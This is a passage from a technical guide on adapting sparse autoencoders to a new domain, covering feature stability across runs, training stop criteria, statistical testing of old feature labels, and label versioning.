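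Such a limit keeps directions similar whether or not they suit the new text. Brzozowski and Chung found that these SAEs had seemed stable across runs because every run started from the same decoder directions. When two runs on Pythia-160M started from random directions, the average cosine distance between them was about 0.35, compared with about 0.17 for two ordinary TopK runs. Warm-starting two adapted copies from the same SAE also makes them agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that their features are right. Brzozowski and Chung also warn that a large mean activation can inflate cosine similarities. Subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine similarity between cluster centres from 0.36 to almost zero.

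### When to stop and when to relabel

During training, the team should track explained variance and L0 (the average number of active features per token) on both domains. For each feature on its list, it should also track the cosine similarity between the old and new decoder vectors, how often the old and new versions of the feature fire together on a fixed set of model activations, and the accuracy of the old probe.

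With fine-tuning, the team should keep the earliest checkpoint that meets the explained variance (EV) threshold, because further training can cause drift for little gain. With SAE Boost, the team should continue training until EV on web text has also recovered. For a new SAE, a flat EV curve isn't a good reason to stop, because training on more data can still make the features more reproducible.

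After training, the team should test each old label on the adapted SAE and on the control retrained on web text. If each test uses 200 passages and accuracy is about 90%, a difference of less than 6 percentage points between the two SAEs could easily be noise. Among 300 labels, about seven would show a larger drop in accuracy by chance, so the team should retest apparent failures on more passages.

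If a label still fits but its probe fails, the team needs only a new cut-off. If the label and probe both work but the decoder direction has changed, the team should retest steering. If the label no longer fits, the team should replace it and check whether another feature now represents the old concept. The team should also store the SAE's version with every label, so that people reading an older analysis can tell which feature 4,217 it refers to.
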